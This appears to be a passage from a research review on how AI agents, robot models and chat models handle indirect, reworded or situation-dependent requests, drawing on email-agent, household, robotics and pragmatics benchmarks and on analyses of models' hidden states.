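| Called a tool, made no unwanted change, left the task unfinished | 0% | 12.2% | 4.4% |

When asked indirectly, the agent nearly always started the task, but in about one attempt in eight it stopped before making the required change. It often never started when the wording was formal. Formal wording significantly reduced unwanted changes, and indirect wording did not increase them.

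The study also reports that indirect wording reduced how closely the agent's calls matched the expected ones, by 8.4 points on a standard measure. This drop is weaker evidence that the agent left work unfinished, because casual wording lowered the same measure by 14.8 points but hardly changed how many tasks the agent completed.

An agent may leave out a required call because it missed the request or because it sensibly asked before deleting something. ToolTalk makes no allowance for the second case. Each conversation follows a fixed script, so an agent that asks a question never gets to act on the answer. Researchers could tell how much of the loss came from caution by counting the failures in which the agent asked a clarifying question.

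Chen and colleagues suspect that agents do worse when a rewrite hides the main request. On WorkBench, the verb that named the task stayed the main verb of the sentence in 31% of direct rewrites, 16% of formal ones, 14% of verbose ones and 5% of indirect ones. The agent lost only 1.9 points on the verbose rewrites, so moving the verb out of its usual place can't be the whole explanation. Removing the verb may matter more, and the indirect rewrites did that in 16% to 40% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

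The formal wording can also mix formality with indirectness. The instructions for the formal rewrites offered "Could you please confirm..." as a model opening, which is a conventional indirect request. An agent might take such an opening as a question to answer in words, which could be one reason it sometimes called no tools, though the study doesn't test this.

### Why the strongest model was not the steadiest

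Chen's team also ran gpt-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on EnronQA and ToolTalk. Indirect wording lowered the score in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and five of the drops were significant.

| Model | EnronQA: original | EnronQA: indirect | ToolTalk: original | ToolTalk: indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 92.8 | −3.2* | 52.7 | −22.4* |
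| gpt-5.4-mini | 91.2 | −3.2* | 37.3 | −19.7* |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 90.2 | −1.5 | 39.3 | −14.3* |

The main model had the highest original score on both benchmarks, but its score also changed significantly most often. It did so in five of the 12 combinations of benchmark and marked style, compared with four for gpt-5.4-mini and one for Kimi.

This is partly because a model that completes more conversations with the original wording has more that it could fail when the wording is indirect. On ToolTalk, indirect wording reduced gpt-5.6-terra's original score by 43%, gpt-5.4-mini's by 53% and Kimi's by 36%, so the smaller OpenAI model had the largest relative drop. With indirect wording, gpt-5.6-terra still completed more conversations (about 30%) than Kimi (25%) or gpt-5.4-mini (18%).

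A higher original score doesn't fully explain a larger drop. Kimi and gpt-5.4-mini had similar original scores on ToolTalk, but formal wording lowered Kimi's score by only 3.5 points and gpt-5.4-mini's by 16.7. On EnronQA, Kimi's consistency depended on the search tool. With the older tool, five of the six marked styles significantly lowered Kimi's accuracy, while only one significantly lowered gpt-5.6-terra's. A ranking of models by consistency could therefore change when a developer replaces another part of the assistant, such as the search tool.

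### One indirect wording per task

The study compares each original task with only one indirect version, so it can't show whether an agent that acts on one hint would also act on a different hint for the same task.

The category of indirect requests is also broad. The appendices list 12 ways of making a request indirect, such as stating a want, giving a reason, pointing out that something is missing and reporting that a third person asked, but they don't give separate results for each. The definition includes both familiar questions like "Do you happen to know...?" and pure hints, so a loss of 22 points could mean that agents handle familiar questions well and hints very badly, or that they handle both moderately badly.

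Some of the drop on ToolTalk may come from rewording in general. The concise rewrites, which were supposed to be harmless, lowered scores by 9.0 points, about as much as emotional or ungrammatical wording did. Indirect wording lowered scores by much more. Formal wording lowered them by only about five points more than the concise control, so the evidence that it hurts performance on ToolTalk is much weaker than the evidence for indirect wording.

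On WorkBench, only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks, mainly because rewrites that hid the action often also lost the detail identifying which record to change. The 10.7-point drop is still calculated over all 90 tasks. If the other 26 tasks kept their original wording, indirect wording lowered the score by about 15 points on the 64 tasks that used it. If they used the rejected rewrites, part of the 10.7-point drop came from requests whose meaning had changed slightly.

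### Household agents and robot arms

Two studies led by Chanyoung Kim each test a different kind of indirect wording, though they use simulated households and robots instead of email. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents that move through a text-based home by typing commands. The researchers reworded each of 226 instructions in 29 ways without changing the task.

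One of the original instructions was to put a book on a side table. Some rewordings stated a want ("I want a book inside the sidetable"), asked about ability ("could you put a book in the sidetable?") or asked permission. The researchers report a combined result for these and four direct rewordings, and agents succeeded about as often with this group as with the original. Agents did noticeably worse when the user asked about the result ("is the book in the sidetable yet?") or hinted ("the sidetable is currently missing a book").

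The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much questions and hints lower success. One agent completed 95.8% of tasks with the original instructions and an average of 89.2% across nine rewordings of the action, two of which were questions or hints. If its success with the other seven matched the original, it averaged about 66% on those two. The same calculation gives about 30% to 81% for four agents that share a base model but were trained differently. So a hint can lower success slightly for one agent and severely for another, even when both share a base model.

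Renaming the objects lowered performance far more. When the instruction used synonyms, such as "novel" for "book", the agent in this example completed only 12% of tasks. Agents of its size could usually interpret the synonyms, matching nearly 80% of them to the right objects in a separate test, but during a task they often saw the object and didn't pick it up.

Hints also showed no effect in a second environment, where agents carry out simple science experiments. Agents scored between 50.4 and 52.2 on instructions with a reworded action, and 50.9 on the originals.

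*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on seven robot-control models, which move a simulated arm based on camera images and an instruction. All ten tasks begin from the same tabletop scene, so the models can identify the task only from the instruction. Success averaged 83% when the wording of the action stayed the same, 48% when the request was a question, and 48% when it was a hint. Many of the instructions in each group also renamed an object, so the gap between these averages is more informative than any one of them. When the whole instruction was unchanged, success averaged about 95%.

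Differences in meaning probably explain little of this gap. Fifteen people compared 205 of the rewordings with their originals, and for 204 of them, a majority judged that both wordings called for the same behaviour. The pairs people disagreed on most were mainly indirect, as we would expect if differences in meaning explained the gap, but there were few such pairs.

The robots failed differently from the email agents. In 80% to 96% of failures, depending on the model, the arm's path was clearly different from its path in successful attempts, which suggests that the model had picked the wrong task. An email agent can reply in words without using its tools, but these robot models can only move. Whether a misunderstood request leads to missing work or wrong actions may therefore depend on what else the system can do.

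### Implicit objects and unstated needs

An instruction can state the action explicitly but leave the robot to work out the object. *RoboIRGBench* (Akelijiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks nearly the same but replaced names with references to something said earlier. For example, a user says that the red cubes are their favourite, then asks the robot to put "one of them" in the bin. The model that did best with explicit instructions fell from 46% success to 30% with these references, and to 17% when it had to infer the object or the number of repetitions through reasoning. A model that used a separate vision-language model to spell out each step fell only from 37% to 36% with the simple references. As in the email study, leaving part of a request implicit lowered performance, although the implicit part was different.

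Even direct commands can fail when an object has an unfamiliar name. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), one robot model always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". An evaluator who changes the object's name while making a request less direct could easily blame indirectness for a failure caused by the new name.

Benchmarks for smart-home assistants are harder to compare with these experiments. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 agents on 600 episodes, but it put implicit intentions and explicit device commands in separate categories with different tasks. *PEC-Home* (2026) looks at commands that get shorter over time, as users stop mentioning the room, the device, the operation or the setting. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether assistants account for needs that the user never mentions. For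 instance, someone who directly asks for Do Not Disturb to be turned on during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

A system can also complete the same work under every wording because it ignores the words. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that robot models were largely insensitive to changes in their instructions and, in further experiments, tended to ignore the instructions completely. The large losses on LIBERO-Para are consistent with this, because every task there starts from the same scene, so a robot that ignores the instruction can't tell which task to do.

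*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested robots with deliberately wrong instructions. On one set of tasks, a model succeeded 98.0% of the time with the right instruction and 96.4% with a wrong one. A paraphrase lowered its success by only 1.6 points, which would look like excellent consistency to an evaluator who hadn't also tested a wrong instruction.

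## Whether models follow the familiar form or the situation

In the email, household and robot experiments, researchers kept the task the same and changed the wording. In the email study by Chen and colleagues, indirect wording lowered the score in every combination of model and benchmark. Drops like these show that wording matters, but if a model's score had stayed the same, we still couldn't tell whether it had worked out what the user wanted. A model that complies with anything beginning "Can you...?" would respond the same way to "Can you open the window?" and "Can you please open the window?", and so would a model that understands why someone in a warm room might ask.

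The two models respond differently when the words stay the same but the situation changes. If Ann were a physiotherapist checking Bob's shoulder, the model that relies on the wording "Can you...?" would still treat her question as a request.

### Why both tests are necessary

Researchers can therefore give a model the same request in different words, in which case its response should stay the same (a rewording test), or the same words in different situations, in which case its response should change (a situation test).

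A rewording test needs two wordings that the same responses would satisfy, or R(w₁, s) = R(w₂, s) in the earlier notation. A situation test uses one wording in two situations, chosen so that R(w, s₁) and R(w, s₂) have no response in common. This can be hard to arrange because one response may work in both situations. For example, if Bob says "Yes" and opens the window, he has both answered the question about his shoulder and carried out the request.

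Most researchers avoid this problem by asking the model what the speaker means instead of letting it act. But a model may pick the right meaning from a list and still do the wrong thing. Lombardi and Lenci argue that evaluations of language models have largely overlooked the link between language and action.

Four imaginary models show why neither test is enough alone:

| How the model responds | Rewording test | Situation test |
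| --- | --- | --- |
| Complies with every "Can you...?" and ignores hints | Passes if all the wordings are familiar | Fails |
| Takes every sentence literally | Consistent, but wrong | Fails |
| Uses the situation, but only with familiar forms | Fails if the wordings include hints | Passes on familiar forms |
| Works out what the speaker wants from the words and the situation | Passes | Passes |

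How a situation test is scored also matters. Suppose one has 50 pairs, and each sentence is a request in one situation and a plain question in the other. A model that always answers "request" gets 50 of the 100 items right, but never both items in a pair. Its 50% accuracy could be mistaken for partial understanding, although the situation has no effect on its answers.

Researchers often publish only the accuracy for each kind of item. If a model is right on a share d of the items with a direct meaning and a share i of those with an indirect meaning, the share of pairs on which it gets both right must lie between

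max(0, d + i − 1) and min(d, i).

With d = 0.9 and i = 0.5, for example, the model could get both right on anything from 40% to 50% of pairs.

### Familiar questions in two settings

Orsini and Brunato built their Italian benchmark, INDIR-IT, partly to test whether models follow the situation rather than the familiar form. Sixty of its 100 scenarios form 30 pairs like the "Can you drive?" pair, each using one familiar wording in two settings. The other 40 use unconventional wordings and are not paired with a literal version.

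Three models rated the same meanings as the Italian speakers on the same five-point scale, including two wrong interpretations of each remark. No person saw both halves of a pair, so nobody could notice the contrast and adjust their ratings to fit. These are the average ratings for the paired scenarios, with the indirect meaning first:

| | Setting favours indirect meaning | Setting favours literal meaning | Shift towards literal meaning |
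| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.64 / 2.57 | 3.60 / 3.58 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 4.90 / 2.87 | 4.03 / 4.03 | 2.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.23 / 2.27 | 3.50 / 3.10 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.90 / 3.80 | 4.27 / 4.53 | 1.36 |

The last column shows how much the indirect meaning's lead shrank when the setting changed. For people it shrank from 2.07 points to 0.02, a shift of 2.05. A model that responded only to the form would have a shift of zero. GPT-4o's shift was almost the same as people's, and even Llama 3 8B, a small model, shifted by a good part of that amount. All three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so pure reliance on form poorly describes even models well behind today's best.

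The averages combine pairs that produced very different results. In one pair, Fausto says "Si può sapere cosa stai facendo?", roughly "Is it possible to know what you're doing?" When Margherita is about to put sugar in the pasta water, people rated the reproach meaning 4.71. When Fausto has only noticed a good smell from the kitchen, they rated the reproach 1.00 and the literal question 4.86. All three models also switched from preferring the reproach to preferring the literal question.

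In another pair, Fausto says "Why don't we make pizza tonight?" Orsini and Brunato meant this to be a real question when Fausto had been sure that Margherita wanted pizza, but the seven Italian speakers who rated that scenario still gave the suggestion an average of 4.57 and the literal question 1.29. GPT-4o and Gemini also kept the suggestion, while Llama switched to the literal question. A scorer using the designers' intention as the answer key would have marked Llama right and the Italian speakers, on average, wrong.

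Therefore, if a model's ratings don't change between situations, the situations may not have been different enough, or the form may be one that keeps its indirect meaning in almost any setting, for people as well as for models. An evaluator can find out which pairs of situations differ enough by collecting human ratings first. Orsini and Brunato used seven people per scenario, which is a small sample, and they didn't control the randomness of the models' answers, so each model's ratings could vary by chance.

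The unconventional scenarios separate the models more. In one, Fausto wants to buy clothes but doesn't trust his own taste, so he asks Margherita "Are you at work tomorrow morning?" People gave 5.00 to the interpretation that he would like her to come along, and 3.57 to the literal question. GPT-4o's ratings were 5 and 4, but Llama's were 3 and 5. Across the 21 unconventional scenarios that people rated, the averages were:

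| | Indirect meaning | Literal meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.22 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o | 4.76 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.44 | 2.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.39 | 4.39 |

Llama rated indirect meanings as highly as GPT-4o did when the form was familiar, but 1.5 points lower when it wasn't. GPT-4o's ratings hardly fell. We would expect Llama's drop from a model that knows the common forms and can't go much beyond them. But Llama also rated the wrong interpretations higher than people did, so general weakness at the task probably explains some of its trouble.

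GPT-4o's success on these scenarios is also hard to interpret because they have no matching versions in which the remark is meant literally. A model that looked for a hidden meaning in every remark would do well on all of them. The scenarios don't give a separate score for requests either, because many involve other acts, such as answering a question indirectly.

### Statements that are only sometimes requests

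"Can you...?" is strongly associated with requests. Most plain statements aren't, so a situation test with statements shows whether a model can recognize a request without a familiar form. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 items of this kind, in 120 pairs, for *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. In one pair, both items use the sentence "It's nice outside." In the first, Cheolsu says it to his wife Younghee to give information after she asks about the weather. In the second, Younghee says it to Cheolsu after he has spent the day on the sofa, to suggest that they go out.

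Each item had four options naming what the speaker was doing, such as "providing information" or "suggesting". One option was always the right answer for the other half of the pair. Twelve models answered every item three times, and 52 people took the same test. The table shows accuracy for five of the models and for people, along with the lowest and highest share of pairs in which they could have got both halves right, given that accuracy.

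| | Direct meaning | Indirect meaning | Both halves right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% | 44–69% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% | 43–58% |
| Mistral-large | 84% | 56% | 39–56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 37% | 0–37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 31% | 0–31% |
| People | 75% | 80% | 55–75% |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse on indirect meanings, by 32 points on average, while people did slightly better on them. The models usually erred by confusing the sentence's two readings, not by picking an unrelated option. They tended to take statements as information, which is the opposite fault from treating everything as a request. Both faults could come from interpreting a sentence by its form rather than by the situation.

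Koo and colleagues rightly describe Claude 3 Opus as the only model with a human-like balance, but its overall accuracy was 71.9%, close to GPT-4's 71.4%. Claude recognized more indirect meanings but also mistook more plain statements for something else. The two models therefore differed mainly in how readily they inferred an indirect meaning, rather than in how well they distinguished the two situations. An evaluation with only indirect items would have put Claude 17 points ahead of GPT-4.

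The items include promises, compliments, and attempts to get someone to do something, such as requests and suggestions. People and most models did worst on the last group. People scored 72% on it, Claude 3 Opus 63%, Mistral-large 38% and GPT-3.5 19%. The published GPT-4 scores for the separate groups are probably a mistake, because they are identical to another model's and don't match GPT-4's overall score.

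Some of those errors came from the answer key. In one item, a restaurant worker says "It's sold out" to customers queuing outside, and the keyed answer is that the worker is suggesting they go elsewhere. All 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information" instead, so the models' answers to this item don't show a failure of understanding. In another item, a speaker points at an air conditioner and says "It's too cold", which 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognized as a request.

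The pairs also give models a possible shortcut. In all three pairs that Koo's team print as examples, the speaker in the direct version is answering a question that someone has just asked. A model could get these versions right by learning that an answer to a question is usually information, without considering what either person wants. The newest model tested dates from April 2024, so the low scores are good evidence that early chat models often missed requests in the form of statements, but little evidence about current ones.

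### When the speaker knows the request can't work

A tighter situation test changes one fact in a story and keeps the rest the same. EPITOME, a collection of six theory-of-mind tasks that Jones and colleagues published in 2024, includes such a test. It has 16 pairs of short passages, and each passage ends with a remark such as "It's cold in here". In every passage, the reader learns of an obstacle, such as a broken heater. The speaker knows about the obstacle in only one passage of each pair.

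Jonathan may well be asking someone to turn on the heater if he doesn't know it is broken, but he is more likely to be complaining if he does. Because the heater is broken in both cases, a model has to keep track of what Jonathan knows as well as whether the request is possible.

Sixty-nine people read eight passages each and said whether the speaker was making a request. Jones and colleagues counted "yes" as correct when the speaker didn't know about the obstacle and "no" when the speaker did. People scored about 62%. A 2022 version of GPT-3 favoured "yes" for every passage and scored 50%. Smaller versions scored about the same, and scores didn't improve consistently with size.

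The difference between people and GPT-3 wasn't statistically significant, so a reader who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the two did equally badly. The pairs show otherwise. Let y₁ be the share of "yes" answers when the speaker is unaware of the obstacle, and y₂ the share when they are aware. With equal numbers of each kind,

accuracy = [y₁ + (1 − y₂)] / 2 = 0.5 + (y₁ − y₂) / 2.

People's accuracy of 62% therefore means that they answered "yes" about 24 percentage points more often when the speaker was unaware, a highly significant difference. GPT-3 answered "yes" equally often whether or not the speaker was aware. Because a model can become less confident and still say "yes", Jones and colleagues also checked whether the speaker's knowledge changed the probabilities behind GPT-3's answers, and found no significant effect.

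People may have scored modestly because Jonathan could know that the heater is broken and still want someone to fetch a blanket or call a repair company. His knowledge rules out a request to turn the heater on, but the question was whether he was making any request at all. A model that answered "yes" for this reason would be marked wrong. GPT-3 might have done so, but it did not distinguish the passages at all, so it more likely relied on the remark itself. With only 16 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the speaker's knowledge.

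Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this task on current models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested related abilities separately, using multiple-choice versions of 46 theory-of-mind tasks on 22 models. Most scores on tasks about non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. But GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a task about whether someone could know something from what they had seen, compared with 96% on one about hidden emotions.

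EPITOME's task needs both abilities, because the model has to recognize that a remark might be a request and work out what the speaker knows. High scores on non-literal language alone therefore don't show that newer models would pass it. The 62% doesn't show that they would fail either, because EPITOME's passages sometimes state what the speaker knows.

### Test items that models can solve without the situation

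Researchers can also test whether the situation matters by removing it. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, removed the stories from an earlier multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell steeply on ironic remarks but only slightly on indirect requests, for both people and models. Many of the requests were apparently clear from the words and answer options alone, so a high score on them couldn't show that people or models had used the story.

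Kim and colleagues designed their picture test, READI, so that the purpose of each remark would depend on the picture. To check this, they gave models pictures from other items. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the two strongest of the eight models they tested, still did well with the wrong pictures. Random guessing would score 25%.

| | English: right picture | English: wrong picture | Korean: right picture | Korean: wrong picture |
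| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 73% | 78% | 65% |

The drops show that the pictures helped, and Kim's team take them as proof that the test depends on the pictures. But the scores that remain matter more for deciding between stored patterns and inference. Gemini fell from 93% to 80% on only 45 English items, a net loss of six correct answers, and it still got 36 right with a picture of an unrelated scene.

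In one published item, a student says "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?", and the correct option, that she wants to borrow the notes, can be chosen without a picture. Showing models the wrong pictures might also have made the results look more dependent on the scene than they were, because an unrelated picture can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. A test with a blank picture would have separated these effects.

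READI also has no items in which the remark is only a remark. Every correct answer is some kind of request or suggestion, so a model that always looked for one would have an advantage. This limits what its results by level of directness can show:

| Form of the request | English: all eight models | Korean: all eight models | English: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | Korean: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
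| Conventional indirect request | 80% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
| Strong hint | 85% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Mild hint or none | 45% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

In English, the models did slightly better on strong hints than on conventional requests, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 got every strong hint right. Strong hints don't use the familiar requesting forms, so this suggests that models can recognize requests without them. Accuracy fell only when the remark no longer mentioned anything connected with the request. Because a strong hint does mention something connected, a model can often link "fresh air" to opening a window by association, without a stored requesting form or much knowledge of the situation.

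Models may do worse on mild hints because they infer poorly, but the drop could also come from the lack of useful words in those hints, and the levels contain different requests. The 102 items are spread over two languages and three levels, so a few unusually hard pictures could also change an average noticeably.

### Recent models can hear requests that nobody made

The newest evidence comes from recordings instead of written stories. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that accept speech as input, most of which also accept video. Some of the 2,078 scenes contain a request to the assistant. Others contain speech that sounds like a request but isn't meant for the assistant, such as a line from a television programme or a question to another person in the room.

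When given only sound, 11 of the 14 models responded to more than half of the scenes in which nobody had asked them for anything. The Gemini models did better. Given both sound and video, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded wrongly in 40.6% of such scenes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27.5%. Questions, commands and complaints misled the models more often than average, while remarks that only mentioned something an assistant can do did so less often.

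The same models had more trouble than usual when a real request was indirect. Chen, Chu and colleagues measured the share of a request's essential details, such as which object the user meant, that each model recovered. For indirect or descriptive requests, this share was about 7 points below the models' averages for scenes with video and 8 points below for sound alone. So the models responded to request-like wording when nobody wanted anything, and they recovered less when a real request lacked that wording. Reliance on familiar forms would lead to both errors.

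Results from two models show why an evaluation needs scenes without a request. With sound alone, Seed 2.0 Lite, from the Chinese company ByteDance, recovered 78% of the essential details in real requests, and Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered 66%. But Seed also responded to 81% of the scenes that called for no response, compared with 16% for Gemini, so Gemini would probably suit a household with a television better.

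However, reliance on form is only one possible cause. To ignore a voice from the television, a model has to detect that it comes from the television, which depends partly on how well the model processes audio. The researchers discarded draft scenes that were easy to judge from the words alone, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants would interrupt people at home. The scenes with and without requests are not matched pairs, so they differ in more than the situation.

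Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept the wording of each question the same and varied the situation. They started with 300 everyday questions and used GPT-4o to write several situations for each, along with what the speaker would mean in each situation. For example, "Don't you feel cold?" becomes a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host sitting in a draught from the window. Models chose among five meanings, each plausible for the same question in some situation, so they couldn't choose the right one from the words alone. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed.

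On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%, while o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. The gap is partly due to how Arai and Ren picked the items. They favoured cases in which people disagreed with models or with the meaning GPT-4o had originally written, and people's answer matched GPT-4o's on only 27% of the hard items. The hard items therefore show where models and people differ but can't be used to estimate how often. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

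Many of the differences between models and people did not come from literal readings. In one item, a parent ignores a child's request for louder music and later asks, with a sheepish look, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn down the volume, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The model gave too much weight to one detail of the situation. It would have been right if it had relied on the form "Could you please...?"

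A model can fail a situation test because it follows a stored pattern and ignores the situation, or because it uses the situation but draws a stronger conclusion than people would. An evaluator can tell these failures apart only by looking at which wrong answer the model chose.

Some failures also disappeared when Arai and Ren changed the instructions. On the full set, GPT-5 nano, a small model, rose from 41% to as much as 73% with instructions on how to reason about the question, the evidence in the situation and the speaker's intention. Larger models gained little or nothing. The small model could evidently make many of these inferences but often didn't without this guidance. A user who hints at a request won't supply such instructions, so the lower score may be closer to what they would experience.

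### Stored patterns that include the situation

A model that passes a situation test must be using more than the form of the sentence, but it may still be relying on a stored pattern that links a form and a typical scene to a response. For example, it may have read many stories in which someone at a dinner table asks "Can you pass the salt?" and many in which a doctor asks "Can you lift your arm?" It could then treat the first as a request and the second as a question by recognizing the dinner table and the doctor, without working out what either speaker wants.

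Researchers can make this explanation less likely by using unusual situations and changing only one relevant fact, as in the passages about the broken heater. They can also change a fact that shouldn't matter. As Arai and Ren point out, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request whether the speaker is indoors or outdoors. In the window example, an evaluator could change the colour of the curtains in one version and have both people learn that the window is nailed shut in another. A model that works out what Ann wants should change its response only when the window is nailed shut. If it changes its response just as often when the curtains are a different colour, it is sensitive to the text of the story but not to what makes the request reasonable.

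None of these experiments combines the two tests by giving a model several wordings of one request in several situations. Doing so could show that a model uses both stored patterns and inference. Suppose Ann says either "Can you open the window?" or "The air feels stuffy", and in some versions both she and Bob know that the window is nailed shut. If this knowledge changes how the model interprets the hint but not the familiar question, the model can use the situation, but the familiar form overrides it. If it changes neither interpretation, the model probably isn't using the situation at all. An evaluator has to vary both the wording and the situation to tell these cases apart.

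## What internal analysis and retraining show

The experiments so far evaluate a model by its responses. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check whether two wordings produce the same internal state, and those who can retrain the model can train it on some wordings and test it on others. Improvement on the untrained wordings supports generalised inference, while improvement on only the trained ones supports stored patterns.

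Nearly all of this work uses reworded questions and task instructions, not indirect requests. It also relies on open models, most of them much smaller than the ones people use every day.

### From a change of wording to a change of answer

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which its layers revise one after another. The final hidden state determines the probability of each possible next fragment of text. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat the part of the model after any given layer as a mathematical function that takes a hidden state and returns the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Two paraphrases produce different hidden states, and Liu and Chu ask how much the function's output can change as a result.

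They use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near one point by a straight line. If a function has a slope of 3 at some point, moving 0.1 along changes the output by about 0.3. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so the slope becomes a gradient, with one slope for each entry. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two paraphrases and y is the right answer, then

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀),

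where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It follows that, approximately,

|change in log P(y)| ≤ (size of the gradient) × (distance between h₀ and h₁).

The right-hand side is an upper bound, so the actual value can be smaller. On a hillside, the steepness and the length of your walk limit how much height you can gain, but you gain none if you walk straight across the slope.

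Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 ways of presenting the same multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the ceiling from rising. An image classifier that they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push paraphrases apart and so have to learn each wording individually, which would strongly support stored patterns.

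The measurements don't establish this. The answer may change much less than the upper bound allows. The two distances also aren't comparable. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2, so a distance of 70 is possible only without rescaling. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between two paraphrases even if their directions stayed nearly the same. The study also doesn't report the distance between two different questions, so we can't tell whether 70 is large.

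In their main experiment, they replaced one paraphrase's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer and let the model continue. Without the replacement, the average difference in log probability in Qwen1.5-4B was 2.49, which means the right answer was typically about 12 times as probable with one wording as with the other. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, or a factor of about two. Sensitivity to wording therefore passes through these hidden states. But the same replacement would probably bring the outputs closer for two unrelated questions as well, so the result doesn't show whether the model had stored the wordings separately.

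Some of the sensitivity may come from format. A few of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a letter is a less obvious continuation. That could also be why, in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in scores than the question did. Two templates begin "Could you provide a response to the following question", a conventional indirect request, but Liu and Chu don't report separate results for them.

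Two hidden states can be far apart and still share the important part. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) looks for that shared part. In one experiment, researchers asked Llama3-8B-Instruct "What emotion does this text express?" about a set of stories, then reworded the question in three other ways. They worked out how a reworded question transformed the model's representations of some stories, then used that transformation to predict the representations of other stories under the original question. In most layers, the question changed the representations in largely the same way whichever wording they used. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the model had learned each wording separately.

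### Same answer by a different route

A model can give different answers to two wordings even when both produce the same intermediate result. In a small example from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B counts repeated items, and the right answer is 10. The researchers compared the number the model favoured going into a late layer with the answer it gave.

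| Wording of the instruction | Number entering the late layer | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" version | 8 | 8 |
| Simple version | 8 | 8 |

With the original wording, the model had the right number late in its computation but gave the wrong answer, while with the "tally" version it had the wrong number at that point but answered correctly. This result comes from one small model on one task, but it shows why a researcher can't infer that answers will match because states match at a single layer, or that states match because the answers do.

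Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for this kind of hidden difference in 50 open models. They measured how words in a question work together. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" jointly mean "beginner", although neither word does alone. To measure the joint effect, the researchers hide words and record a score v, the log odds that the model gives to the right answer. For two words, the interaction is

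I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

Suppose the score is 2.0 with both words, 0.1 with "green" alone, 0.2 with "hand" alone and 0 with neither. The interaction is then 1.7, most of the effect. The same calculation extends to larger groups of words, and the interactions add up exactly to the model's score. Most interactions are close to zero, so the researchers keep only the strong ones.

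They then change the template around the question and check which interactions remain. One question was "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as options. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from dogs, the correct answer, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one linking "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which had supported the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

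An evaluator who compares answers would notice that switch but would miss that much of the same instability occurs when the answer stays the same. In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half even though the model gave the same answer. So a model with a low flip rate may be reaching the same answer in different ways, and a slightly larger change of wording might change the answer too.

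Their overall measure is the average relative change:

|I₁ − I₂| / [(|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2],

where I₁ and I₂ are the same interaction under two templates. It is 0 if nothing changes, 0.67 if one value is twice the other, and 2 if the sign reverses. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the steadiest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was far from stable by this standard. Models whose answers changed more often also tended to score higher.

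The scores may make models look less stable than they are in normal use. Hiding words produces broken sentences that no user would type, and a model might handle those erratically while processing the full question the same way every time. A relative measure also gives the doubling of a small interaction as much weight as the doubling of a large one. Comparing the scores with those for templates that change the question would show how much instability counts as a lot.

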